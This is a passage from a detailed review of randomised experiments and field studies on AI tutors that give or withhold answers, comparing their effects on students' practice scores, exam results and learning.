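| How much did you learn from the session? | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
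| How well did you do on the exam? | No reliable difference | Better |
| How useful was the practice for the exam? | No reliable difference | More useful |
| How many minutes of exam time would you give up to have the tool? | 2.2 more | 3.7 more |

If students with the answer-giving tutor learned less, they did not notice. Those with the hint-based tutor had a higher opinion of their exam performance than the control group had of its own, though the two groups scored about the same. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning, while teachers tended to dismiss the advantages of AI.

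The last question is the study's closest measure of how much students valued each tutor. Both figures are relative to the control group, whose members said how much time they would give up for ChatGPT. The working paper's text reports 2.5 minutes for the answer-giving tutor, but its table lists 2.245. The hint-based tutor scored higher on this question and on the usefulness of the practice.

The Harvard physics experiment described earlier would have suggested the opposite, since the students there who had to work harder felt they had learned less. One plausible explanation is that the Turkish students with hints didn't experience failure. During practice, they scored more than twice as many points as students with a textbook and about 50% more than students with the answer-giving tutor. Hints that lead to a correct answer may feel different from group work that leaves students confused.

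The survey is still limited evidence that students prefer hints. Each student used only one of the tutors, so nobody chose between them, and the working paper does not directly test whether the two groups' answers differed. The question about exam time also measures how useful students think a tool would be during a test. A tutor that has the correct solution and will confirm an answer is useful in an exam, probably more so than one that gets half the problems wrong. Students may have liked the hint-based tutor for its accuracy and put up with its withholding answers.

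### Withholding and accuracy changed together

The experiment also can't show how much any one feature of the hint-based tutor affected the scores, because several features changed together. The tutor held back answers, had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and asked for students' work before helping. Separating these effects would take at least one more arm, such as an answer-giving tutor with the correct solutions in its prompt.

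Much of the hint-based tutor's large lead in practice scores probably came from the correct solutions in its answer key and had little to do with how it taught. The evidence is indirect and comes from the analysis of GPT-4's errors. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, where the answer key should have mattered least, the answer-giving tutor raised practice scores by an estimated 0.362 and the hint-based tutor by 0.337, so the lead disappears.

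On the exam problems that match those practice problems, the answer-giving tutor's effect was −0.035 and the hint-based tutor's was +0.029, a gap of 0.064, slightly larger than the overall gap of 0.050. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the tutors' accuracy explains why the hint-based group did better in practice but not why it did better on the exam, so withholding answers is a likely cause of the exam difference. The evidence is weak, however, because neither estimate differs reliably from zero and both rest on the same 44 classes. Later experiments have varied access to answers more directly.

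The bundle also makes it harder to apply the results to other tutors. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that experiments with customised tutors reveal more about those tutors than about the chatbots students use in practice. A study mode in a general chatbot can hold back an answer, but it has no notes from the student's teacher on the mistakes the class tends to make.

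### The students and the moment of the test

The students were practising material they had already been taught, and in theory hints work better than answers for that kind of practice. But low practice scores in the control group suggest that many students had not understood the lessons, so some were probably closer to beginners.

During practice, the answer-giving tutor raised scores more for students with lower earlier grades, by 0.178 against about 0.10 for students with above-median grades. On the exam, the estimated loss was 0.042 for the weaker students and 0.068 for the stronger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tutors narrowed the spread of scores within a class during practice, but not on the exam.

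The exam came minutes after practice, and students took no later test. A delayed test might have favoured the hint-based group, as the retrieval research suggests, or shown that a small loss in the answer-giving group faded once students revised for their next exam. The experiment covered one school and one subject, when chatbots were still new to most students. Sungu told Dolan that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

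GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would make far fewer mistakes on school problems. Judging by the estimates for problems that GPT-4 always solved, an answer-giving tutor that was always right would probably match the hint-based tutor in practice scores. Students might well like it more than they liked GPT Base. The exam estimate for those problems is still negative, at −0.035, so better answers would not necessarily remove the loss in exam scores. They could even increase it, since students have less reason to check answers that are nearly always right.

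## Other experiments that varied access to answers

Since the Turkish experiment, some researchers have told ChatGPT not to give final answers, while others have taught students how to ask for help, made them wait for it or forbidden AI altogether. Their results differ. In one experiment, students with a guided version of ChatGPT did much better on a later exam than students with the ordinary version. In two others, students learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without AI. Differences in the tasks and in what the comparison groups could use explain much of the disagreement.

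### Telling the chatbot to withhold the answer

Li, Liu and Ye (2026) ran the experiment most like the Turkish one, a preregistered randomised trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities, reported in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* Students practised problems with a search engine, ordinary ChatGPT or a guided version of it, then took an exam on paper with no tools. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the guided one had an extra prompt of about 200 words telling it to break the problem down, supply background knowledge, let students reach the answer themselves and never give the final answer.

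The figures here come from *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the working paper. The review misnames the researchers in its text and gives no confidence intervals, so its details may be unreliable.

During practice, students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than students with the search engine. On the exam, they scored 4.18 points lower overall and 7.72 points lower on multiple-choice questions. The group with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search group and 13.41 points higher than the ordinary ChatGPT group (p < 0.001 for both). The advantage also appeared in another assessment weeks later.

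This is a better result for hints than the Turkish one, where the hint-based group only matched students with a textbook. It is also harder to attribute to accuracy, because the Turkish hint-based tutor had an answer key, whereas here the same model worked from a short general prompt. However, the prompt called for background knowledge and smaller steps as well as forbidding the answer, so a chatbot that provided both and then gave the solution might have done as well.

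Students using the guided version spent about a minute and a half on each problem, compared with about a minute for those using ordinary ChatGPT, and their answers were less similar to the chatbot's wording. Each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more exam points in the guided group, but practice time had no reliable association with scores in the ordinary ChatGPT group. If the association arose only because diligent students practise longer and score higher, it should have appeared in both groups.

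The guided version helped students more if they already knew the course, by about 6.6 extra points for each step on the researchers' familiarity scale. Cognitive load theory predicts this, since a student who knows little has less knowledge to work from when the tutor doesn't give the answer.

Students also rated the guided version higher for information quality, usefulness and learning, yet they used the ordinary version 12.9% more often. *The Answer Machine* treats this as students choosing the easier tool, but it may only mean that students with the ordinary version used it more often than students with the guided version used theirs.

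Khurana and Liew also compared AI that withholds answers with AI that gives them, but they did not measure learning. Their 48 students, all high achievers at a Texas high school, each worked with ChatGPT (GPT-5 Instant) in three modes. In tutor mode, ChatGPT was instructed to ask guiding questions and not to give the final answer. In collaborator mode, it was instructed to give the reasoning and the answer, and in solver mode, to give the solution with no explanation.

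The two researchers scored how students started on each task, how they worked through it and how stressed they seemed. All three scores differed significantly between modes, but the researchers were judging behaviour under conditions they had set up themselves. Differences in brain activity were not significant. The quizzes included questions without AI, but the researchers used them to look for after-effects in brain activity and did not compare students' scores on them. The prompts are still useful because they separate an answer with its reasoning from an answer alone, two kinds of help that most experiments lump together.

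### Teaching students how to ask

A teacher can also leave the chatbot unrestricted and tell students how to use it. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tried this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. They divided 50 engineering students into three groups. One had no AI, one could freely use a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini during practice, and one received guidance on using the same chatbot.

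The guided students had a training session and weekly reminders of six sets of rules, such as asking for the reasoning before the answer, requesting one step at a time and checking the model's output. The chatbot could still give them a full solution. All students wrote out their practice answers by hand, so even those who copied had to go through the solution line by line.

On a final exam two weeks after the last quiz, the guided group averaged 70.4 out of 100, the free-use group 56.2 and the group without AI 56.0. On the last practice assignment, the free-use group had scored highest, with 66.0, while the other two groups each scored about 52. The pattern resembles that of Li and colleagues, but with only 37 students in the final analysis, chance could explain it. The 95% confidence intervals for the guided group's exam lead are −1.0 to 28.7 points over the free-use group and −2.7 to 31.1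 points over the group without AI.

Another weakness is that the researchers did not assign students at random. They balanced the groups by hand, using scores from the first week, and later moved four students based on how they had used the chatbot. Two free users who behaved like guided ones joined the guided group, and two guided students joined the free group. The researchers decided on these moves before looking at the results, so they could not choose the grouping that gave the best result. But careful students may both ask better questions and learn more, so sorting students by their questions could confuse the effect of guidance with the effect of being careful.

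The guidance had a modest effect on behaviour. In the groups as originally assigned, guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six sets of rules, compared with 2.4 for free users, who had no training.

Guidance can also help when answers are not withheld. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on learning basic concepts in construction, reported in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*. After a shared introduction, participants reviewed the material from slides, with an AI tool they could use as they liked, or with the same tool and a sequence of five kinds of prompt. Students following the sequence would first ask for an explanation of a concept in two or three simple sentences, then its most important points, then a real-world example. The last two steps dealt with telling concepts apart and correcting misunderstandings.

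The AI supplied all of this, including the list of key points that a stricter tutor might have made students write themselves. Students who followed the sequence scored 2 to 3 points higher, out of 18, on questions that asked for explanations (p < 0.01). Multiple-choice scores did not differ significantly, and students who used the AI without guidance did about as well as those who used the slides. In this experiment, the benefit came from structuring the conversation, without withholding answers.

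In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study a new topic in a laboratory with web browsing only, AI assistance or guided AI. Access to AI had no overall effect on how students did in an exam they took without it. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from guided AI, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. The lack of an overall effect in such a large sample is evidence against expecting guidance to help students reliably.

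### Making students wait

Another way to restrict a tutor is to withhold it until students have worked alone for a while. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. Students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after reading alone for ten minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test, without the text or the tutor, and earned money for each correct answer.

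Students with immediate access did best, scoring 0.34 SD above the text-only group (95% CI about 0.11 to 0.56). Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD above it (95% CI about −0.11 to 0.37). The researchers had instead predicted, in their preregistration, that students who read first would learn more.

The gap between immediate and delayed access is described as significant in the paper's abstract, but its p-value is 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result is stronger evidence against the predicted benefit of waiting than for a benefit of immediate access. The reported figures imply an interval for the gap of about −0.01 to 0.42 SD, where positive values favour immediate access, so any benefit from waiting within that interval is at most about 0.01 SD.

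Students with immediate access still read on their own first, for an average of 5.7 minutes, then asked more questions as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent their first message about a minute after the tutor appeared, then sent more in quick succession. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students' questions piled up while they read, whereas those with immediate access could clear up a confusing passage before going on. Because students who waited also had ten minutes less with the tutor, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wait from that of the shorter time.

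Students in this experiment had no help for the first ten minutes, not even with words they did not understand, and then had a tutor that would answer any question. A hint-based tutor, by contrast, responds from the start but withholds answers. The delay also differs from productive failure, because these students spent it reading and had no problem to attempt.

Enjoyment did not follow the same pattern as the test scores. Students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test 0.31 SD more than the text-only group did, while the 0.20 SD increase for immediate access was not statistically significant. The two AI groups did not differ reliably in enjoyment or in how well they thought they had done. Both recommended reading for about 15 and a half minutes before turning to the tutor, even though the students with immediate access had scored well without waiting.

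### Allowing an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing from a short text and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool without restrictions, and almost all who used one chose ChatGPT, which the researchers provided with GPT-4o. The other half could search the web but not use AI.

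On a five-question test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 SD (p = 0.034). Students in the AI group were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on this test, which the researchers estimate could account for up to a third of the difference. A new ten-question test a week later is therefore more informative. The AI group was still 5.1 percentage points ahead, again 0.27 SD (p = 0.027). Only about two-thirds of the AI group had used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

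Access to AI barely changed the quality of the essays in the first session, but a week later, when everyone wrote without help, the AI group's essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. The researchers also used a language model to sort students' conversations with the chatbot by whether it had worked with the student, for example by explaining a concept, or had done the work for them.

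| How students used the chatbot | Essay with AI | Essay a week later | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To explain and give feedback | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD | +0.44 SD | +0.29 SD |
| To write for them | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD | +0.33 SD | +0.19 SD |

Students who had the chatbot write for them gained a lot on the first essay but kept none of that gain. This part of the evidence is weak because students chose how to use the chatbot, the groups had only about 35 and 23 people, and none of the effects a week later were statistically significant. Even the students who had the chatbot write for them did not score lower on the tests than the web group.

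The AI group also enjoyed the task more, by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but did not think they knew more than the other group did. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, far above the actual figure of 5. Students who had used it guessed about 4.

Students in this experiment had little to gain from finishing early. They spent as long learning with AI as without it, and used some of the time they saved on drafting to read and search. Contractor and Reyes warn that students may not do this in ordinary coursework, where many use AI to save time.

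*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Over about two years, scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and by 18% on the college entrance exam.

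Pupils in this study decided for themselves whether and when to use AI, so it was not an experiment. The researchers compared changes in their scores with those of pupils who never took it up. The comparison is fair only if both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. If a new phone leads a pupil both to start using AI and to study less, the method would count the whole fall in scores as an effect of AI.

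The losses are also implausibly large by the standards of education research. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, or about 0.7 SD measured against the usual spread of scores in a single subject. Even the smaller figure is more than three times Kraft's threshold for a large effect. Months of copied homework could well do more damage than one afternoon of chatbot use, but some of the difference may reflect changes in pupils' lives that coincided with AI use.

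The breakdown by behaviour is more useful for comparing tutors. About 81% of the pupils using AI finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without it and still got high marks, so they were probably having the AI do the work. The losses were concentrated in this group. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, although they had access to the same answers.

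### The studies side by side

The table shows the main differences in design. "Withheld" means anything the tutor, the rules or the timing kept from some students. Only the studies by Li, Fischer and Contractor and their colleagues both assigned students at random and measured learning.

| Study | Sample and task | Model | What was withheld | Comparison group | Delay before the test | Effect without AI |
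| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 583 students, analytics problems | GPT-4 | Final answers, in the guided version | Web search, and ordinary ChatGPT | Exam after practice, another assessment weeks later | Guided: +9.23 points over search, +13.41 over ChatGPT (both p < 0.001). ChatGPT: −4.18 against search |
| Amanlou and colleagues | 37 students analysed, probability problems | GPT-4o-mini | Nothing; students had rules for asking | Free use, and no AI | Two weeks | Guided: +14.2 points over free use (−1.0 to 28.7), +14.4 over no AI (−2.7 to 31.1) |
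| Fischer and colleagues | 334 students, economics text | GPT-4 | All AI help, for 10 of 25 minutes | Text only | None | Immediate: +0.34 SD (0.11 to 0.56). Delayed: +0.13 SD (−0.11 to 0.37) |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, short text and essay | Mostly GPT-4o | Nothing | Web search without AI | Minutes, then a week | +0.27 SD (p = 0.034), then +0.27 SD (p = 0.027) |
| Strömberg and colleagues | 26,811 pupils, homework | Pupils' own choice | Nothing | Pupils who never took up AI | Monthly exams, and entrance exams over about two years | −20% on monthly exams, −18% and −24% on entrance exams; uncertain because pupils chose whether to use AI |
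| Khurana and Liew | 48 pupils, short quizzes | GPT-5 Instant | Final answers in tutor mode, explanations in solver mode | The same pupils in other modes | No test of learning | Not measured |

### Explaining a text and solving a problem

Ordinary chatbots had the best results where students were learning from a text and the worst where they were practising problems. In the analytics courses, as in the Turkish school, the exam tested what students had just practised. Students who relied on full solutions missed that practice because they didn't solve the problems themselves.

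The Berlin experiment tested students on what the textbook said. An explanation of a difficult paragraph may make it easier to read and remember, but students still have to do both. Nobody in the experiment could take notes or highlight, so the text-only group could do little for 25 minutes except read and reread, and rereading did poorly in Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiments. A chatbot might help simply by breaking up the rereading with questions.

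The Middlebury students did both kinds of task, and their results fit this account. They scored better on a test a week later when they had used the chatbot for explanations. Having it write an essay, which is closer to having it solve a problem, improved that essay but not the next one. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found from their students' messages that those who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot completed more of them but did worse on the exam. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) also found that chatbot use in programming courses could help or harm learning. Amanlou and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that asking for solutions instead of explanations harms learning.

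School subjects are a poor guide to the kind of task students face. The Chinese pupils lost most in politics and geography, about 27%, and less in science and mathematics, about 22%, even though much of politics and geography consists of learning from texts. Pupils can have a chatbot write a geography answer as easily as solve an equation. The loss seems to depend on whether the chatbot does the part of the work that the student would have learned from.

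The timing of the tests explains less. Retrieval research suggests that an immediate test could overstate how much students learn from answer-giving tutors, and the Berlin result might be smaller on a test a week later. But the gain at Middlebury lasted a week, so it was not just a short-lived effect of having seen the answers.

### What the comparison group could use

Control groups "without AI" may have a textbook, slides, a search engine or nothing, and how well a tutor appears to work can depend on which of these they have. The Turkish control group had no devices, so they couldn't easily look up solutions. The control group in the analytics courses had a search engine, which can lead students to explanations and sometimes to answers. That group's 4.18-point lead over the ChatGPT group therefore doesn't show how ChatGPT compares with practising alone. ChatGPT might still have been better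 than practising alone if searching helped students learn, but practising alone might have beaten both if students used the search engine to copy.

The comparison group at Middlebury also used web search, but there the AI group did better. The task probably explains some of this. It probably also mattered that Contractor and Reyes gave the AI group AI in addition to the text and web search that both groups had.

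*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) reports a field experiment on informal learning in which people using ChatGPT learned less on average than people using Google. The ChatGPT users relied more on the chatbot to select information and learned more passively, and many found it frustrating to try to regain control. ChatGPT also tended to produce finished solutions instead of explaining how and why things work. Students with a set text have less to lose from letting a chatbot select information, because someone has already chosen their material.

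### Results that do not fit the rule that hints beat answers

On average, students in these studies did not learn more from an answer-giving tutor than from a hint-based one on the same task. Li and colleagues found a large advantage for hints. The Turkish and Tehran results also favour hints but are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, and in Tehran students got hints only if they asked for them. The rule is reasonably well supported for practising problems, mainly by one large trial.

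Withholding answers is a poor general explanation of when AI helps. It was not necessary in Berlin, where students with ordinary chatbots gained 0.34 SD, or at Middlebury, where they kept a gain of 0.27 SD for a week. Hou and colleagues also improved students' explanations without withholding anything. In the Turkish school, withholding answers was not enough to raise exam scores.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments that compared students with and without AI on an unassisted test. Students with AI scored 0.18 SD higher on average. The loss in the Turkish answer-giving group is among the worst results in that set, so it is a poor guide to the effects of AI tools in general. However, the average combines hint-based tutors with ordinary chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how either would do alone.

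The experiments with the clearest gains from ordinary chatbots did not include a hint-based tutor. A tutor that answered "What does this paragraph mean?" with another question might have made the Berlin students think harder about the text, or it might only have used up their 25 minutes. Franco and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave guided AI to students learning a new topic. They found no overall effect, which gives little reason to expect that hints would have done better.

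## Trials of hint-based tutors against no AI tutor

A school considering buying a hint-based tutor mainly needs to know whether it works better than what students already have, such as lessons or practice software. Trials making this comparison have had very different results. In a Harvard physics course, students with a tutor learned about twice as much as students in class. In Tennessee middle schools, adding a tutor to practice software produced a small and uncertain gain. At the University of Maryland, students got lower grades in courses that offered a tutor.

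None of these trials included a group with an answer-giving tutor, so they can't show that withholding answers caused the result. Much of the disagreement between their results seems to come from what the tutor replaced and whether students had to use it. Records of tutoring conversations suggest that results also differ because tutors with guardrails vary a lot in what they do when a hint fails.

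### A physics tutor in place of a class

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and three colleagues ran a randomised trial in Physical Sciences 2, an introductory course at Harvard, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Some students worked at home with Kestin's step-by-step tutor, described earlier, while others learned in class by active learning, the approach that had outperformed lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment. According to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, the trial had 194 students, and those with the tutor learned more than twice as much in less time. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

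Active learning is harder to outperform than a textbook or a lecture. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller called the result shocking because the course was already very well taught, with methods the staff had revised many times.

The tutor didn't have to work out the physics itself, as an ordinary chatbot would, because, according to Liang, the researchers put correct step-by-step answers in its prompts. To make sure students used it, staff scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED, which doubts that even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin had not yet tested it over a whole semester. He had also tried it as a homework assistant, and it looked promising for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

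The advantage may come mostly from pacing rather than hints, because a student alone with a tutor can slow down or skip ahead, while a class has to move more or less together. An answer-giving tutor would have allowed the same flexibility, and this trial can't show whether it would have done as well.

### Practice software with and without a tutor

The largest trial took place in March 2026 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested NUMI, a mathematics practice platform they had built for the trial. Alp Sungu, a member of the team, also worked on the Turkish experiment. Students practised for one class period and took a short test in class about a week later.

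Everyone watched a video and then worked through problems with immediate feedback. Students without the AI tutor saw a full worked solution whenever they got a problem wrong. Students with the tutor could sometimes click a button for help getting started, which offered two possible first steps, one of them based on a common mistake. After a wrong answer, the tutor took them through the solution step by step. If they made more mistakes, they got a mix of more walkthroughs and the solution itself.

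The software without AI therefore gave the answer after an attempt, and the tutor eventually gave it too. This makes the trial a stricter test than a comparison with a textbook, because both groups got help and only the kind of help differed.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also randomly varied the rule for moving on. Half the students had to get three problems in a row right before continuing, while the rest could move on more freely. They expected the tutor to help more under the strict rule, because a student who got one answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next problem.

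Among students without the tutor, the strict rule increased the number of problems completed in the first exercise by 4.6, but the number answered correctly by only 1.2. It raised their chance of reaching three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but they did no better on the test a week later.

The tutor had its clearest effect after mistakes. Under the strict rule, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach it, so they got through fewer problems in the lesson. These figures are less reliable than the test results because the tutor also affected how many mistakes students made, so the two groups' mistakes may not be comparable.

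Of the students with both the tutor and the strict rule, 40.2% correctly answered the test question that matched their first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those with only the rule. Oreopoulos and colleagues report the difference as 3.1 points with a p-value of 0.065, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.4 points. The two groups did equally well on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised, so the tutor group doesn't seem to have been better at mathematics in general. Under the looser rule, the tutor made almost no difference.

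A gain of 3.1 points on a single right-or-wrong question is only about 0.06 SD, but the tutor may have added almost as much as the practice itself. Students with neither the tutor nor the strict rule scored 4.3 points higher on the first-exercise question they had practised for than on the one they hadn't.

The researchers also emphasise the most favourable of several results. Results from the second exercise were less clear, partly because students with the tutor had less time left for it. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an education think tank, that he didn't want to call AI a game changer, though he saw "at least some hints" that it was better than no AI.

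Two details of the trial affect how far the result applies elsewhere. The website ran slowly early in the week, which probably hurt the tutor group more, and results were better when there were fewer delays. Only about 42% of the students given both the tutor and the strict rule typed a substantive message about mathematics. Most of the help came through buttons and automatic walkthroughs, so a chatbot that waits for students to ask might do worse.

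### A Python course in which everyone had the tutor

A trial in Taiwan that is sometimes listed with these had no group without an AI tutor. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes how a University of Pennsylvania team taught Python to nearly 800 high-school students in a five-month online course after school. All the students had the same tutor, which its designers built not to give away answers. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on how the student was doing, including how well their conversations with the tutor were going.

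Students with the personalised order scored higher on the final exam, a gain the researchers equated to six to nine months of schooling. Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". These students also practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, which may explain much of the gain. Students new to Python gained more from the personalised order, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed order.

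The students had all volunteered for the course, so less willing students might respond differently. The trial still gives reason for caution about the others, because two groups with identical guardrails got quite different exam results because of which problems they practised. When a trial compares a whole tutoring product with no tutor, it is easy to credit the guardrail with an effect that something else caused.

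### An optional assistant in Maryland courses

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the least encouraging result. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor selected.

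Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online activities, including discussions, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents did not complete college as for other students.

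The trial does not isolate the effect of hints because instructors chose between a direct instruction mode and a tutoring mode, so some students may have had something close to an answer-giving tutor. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

The grade loss is less certain than the sample size suggests. Liu and colleagues randomised instructors, not students, so their trial has the same weakness as the Turkish experiment with its 44 classes. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could produce part of the gap. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, with a p-value below 0.10 but apparently not below the usual 0.05 cut-off. The October 2026 version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student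 Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger estimate in its abstract.

A final grade is also not an unassisted test. Instructors knew whether their course had the assistant, and many courses give credit for quizzes and assignments, so students who skipped some could get a lower grade without having learned less. Participation could also differ between the groups because some instructors happened to set more online activities.

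The loss of 0.37 SD is surprisingly large for an optional tool. Some students in the courses with the assistant never used it, so if it harmed only those who did, their average loss must have been more than 0.37 SD. That is large even compared with the loss among the Turkish students who had GPT-4 give them answers in class. The assistant may well have lowered scores, but a loss smaller than 0.37 SD seems more likely.

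Some evidence suggests how a loss could happen. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same courses to say they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. Homework scores didn't rise and may have fallen, whereas both tutors in the Turkish experiment raised practice scores. The Maryland students may have done less of the course once they had a quick way to get information about it.

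Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a mathematics tutor called Goblins in Arizona middle schools. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. As Barshay points out, the frequent users may just have been more motivated. Teachers chose the problems, and students used Goblins to work through them. The Harvard and Tennessee tutors also came with set work at a set time. In Maryland, by contrast, the assistant was added to the course site, and students could use it instead of doing the work.

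### What tutors do when a student is stuck

The trials measure results but give little idea of what a tutor did in each conversation. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compares three tutors' replies to each of 150 moments in an introductory chemistry course at a US university when a student had made a mistake, sounded unsure or asked for help.

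The students had used only the guided tutor, which ran on GPT-4o. Its prompt contained a series of questions with their correct answers and an instruction to give more specific hints when a student replied incorrectly. The researchers generated the other tutors' replies with a newer model, GPT-5.6. They instructed the baseline tutor only to respond as a tutor, and the no-answer tutor to guide the student towards the solution without giving it.

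| Share of replies that contained | Baseline tutor | No-answer tutor | Guided tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A direct answer | 50.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| A partial answer or hint | 43.3% | 0% | 39.3% |
| A follow-up question | 62.7% | 100% | 35.3% |
| A response to the student's mistake | 37.3% | 33.3% | 16.0% |

The no-answer tutor asked a question in every reply and never gave a hint. A third of its replies also addressed the student's mistake, but it used only three combinations of such moves, compared with 51 for the guided tutor.

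One problem involved a sample of cobalt that contained two isotopes, which are forms of an element with different atomic masses. A student suggested that the sample's average atomic mass was greater than that of either isotope. The baseline tutor set out the whole calculation. The no-answer tutor told the student to test the idea, then asked how to express the fraction of each isotope, but did not explain what was wrong. The guided tutor explained that a weighted average has to lie between the two masses, then asked how the student could use that fact.

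Students never saw the baseline and no-answer replies, so the comparison shows how differently tutors can behave but not which teaches best. The guided tutor also used a different model and prompt from the others, so the prompt may not account for all the variety.

Ahtisham and colleagues also analysed 1,260 real sessions with the guided tutor. They counted a student as having recovered if the student's next message was completely correct. Students recovered 39.7% of the time after one message showing they were stuck, but only 18.8% of the time after six or more in a row.

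Questions seemed to help most when a student first got stuck. At that point, recovery was about 20 percentage points more likely if the tutor asked one of its scripted questions, but by the fourth message the advantage was only 3 points. Over the same period, the advantage of addressing the student's mistake grew from 5 points to 12. The assistance dilemma can therefore arise within a single conversation, as questions become less useful the longer a student stays stuck.

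The tutor often kept asking questions even after a scripted question had failed. Asking another one led to recovery in 28.1% of 299 cases, while addressing the mistake led to recovery in 39.8% of 88 cases. About a fifth of the sessions ended before the student reached the calculation. In those sessions, the tutor and student kept returning to the basic concepts. Even when they reached the point of planning a strategy, 60% of the next turns went back to concepts, compared with 18% in sessions that reached the calculation.

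These patterns can't show that a different reply would have kept students going. Students who stay stuck longer may know less chemistry to begin with, which would make any reply look less effective. A correct next message is also a poor measure of learning, and it may favour replies that ask questions, because these give the student an obvious chance to answer correctly.

Conversations about programming are another reason not to treat all answers alike. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) analysed 16,851 ChatGPT replies to students in a university course on artificial intelligence, using a language model to judge whether each student's next message was productive, for example because it applied the advice or asked a meaningful follow-up question.

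Students continued productively after 62.7% of direct answers, the lowest share for any type of reply, and after 82.4% of replies that checked their own work. But the researchers counted a reply as a direct answer only if it came with little explanation. Students continued productively after 78.1% of replies that mainly supplied code, about the same as the 76.9% for hints.

The type of reply was only weakly associated with what students did next. Part of that association probably reflects differences between students, since those who send in work for checking have already made an attempt. The differences between reply types were largest when students seemed overloaded and almost absent when they asked straightforward conceptual questions. Adjusting replies when a student is struggling may therefore help more than following one policy throughout.

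### Two essay tutors that both withheld text

Adding a diagnosis to a tutor that already withholds answers should help if a tutor needs to work out what a student finds difficult. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Is Not Writing* with 65 students at four Swiss secondary schools. The students wrote an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with one of two chatbots.

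Both chatbots used the same small language model and interface, and the researchers instructed both not to write any of the essay. The control chatbot had a single tutoring prompt. The other, called MAIKE, first analysed the essay for weak arguments, then generated eight questions about them and chose one to ask. It kept a record of what the student seemed to understand, and used the conversation so far to review each revision.

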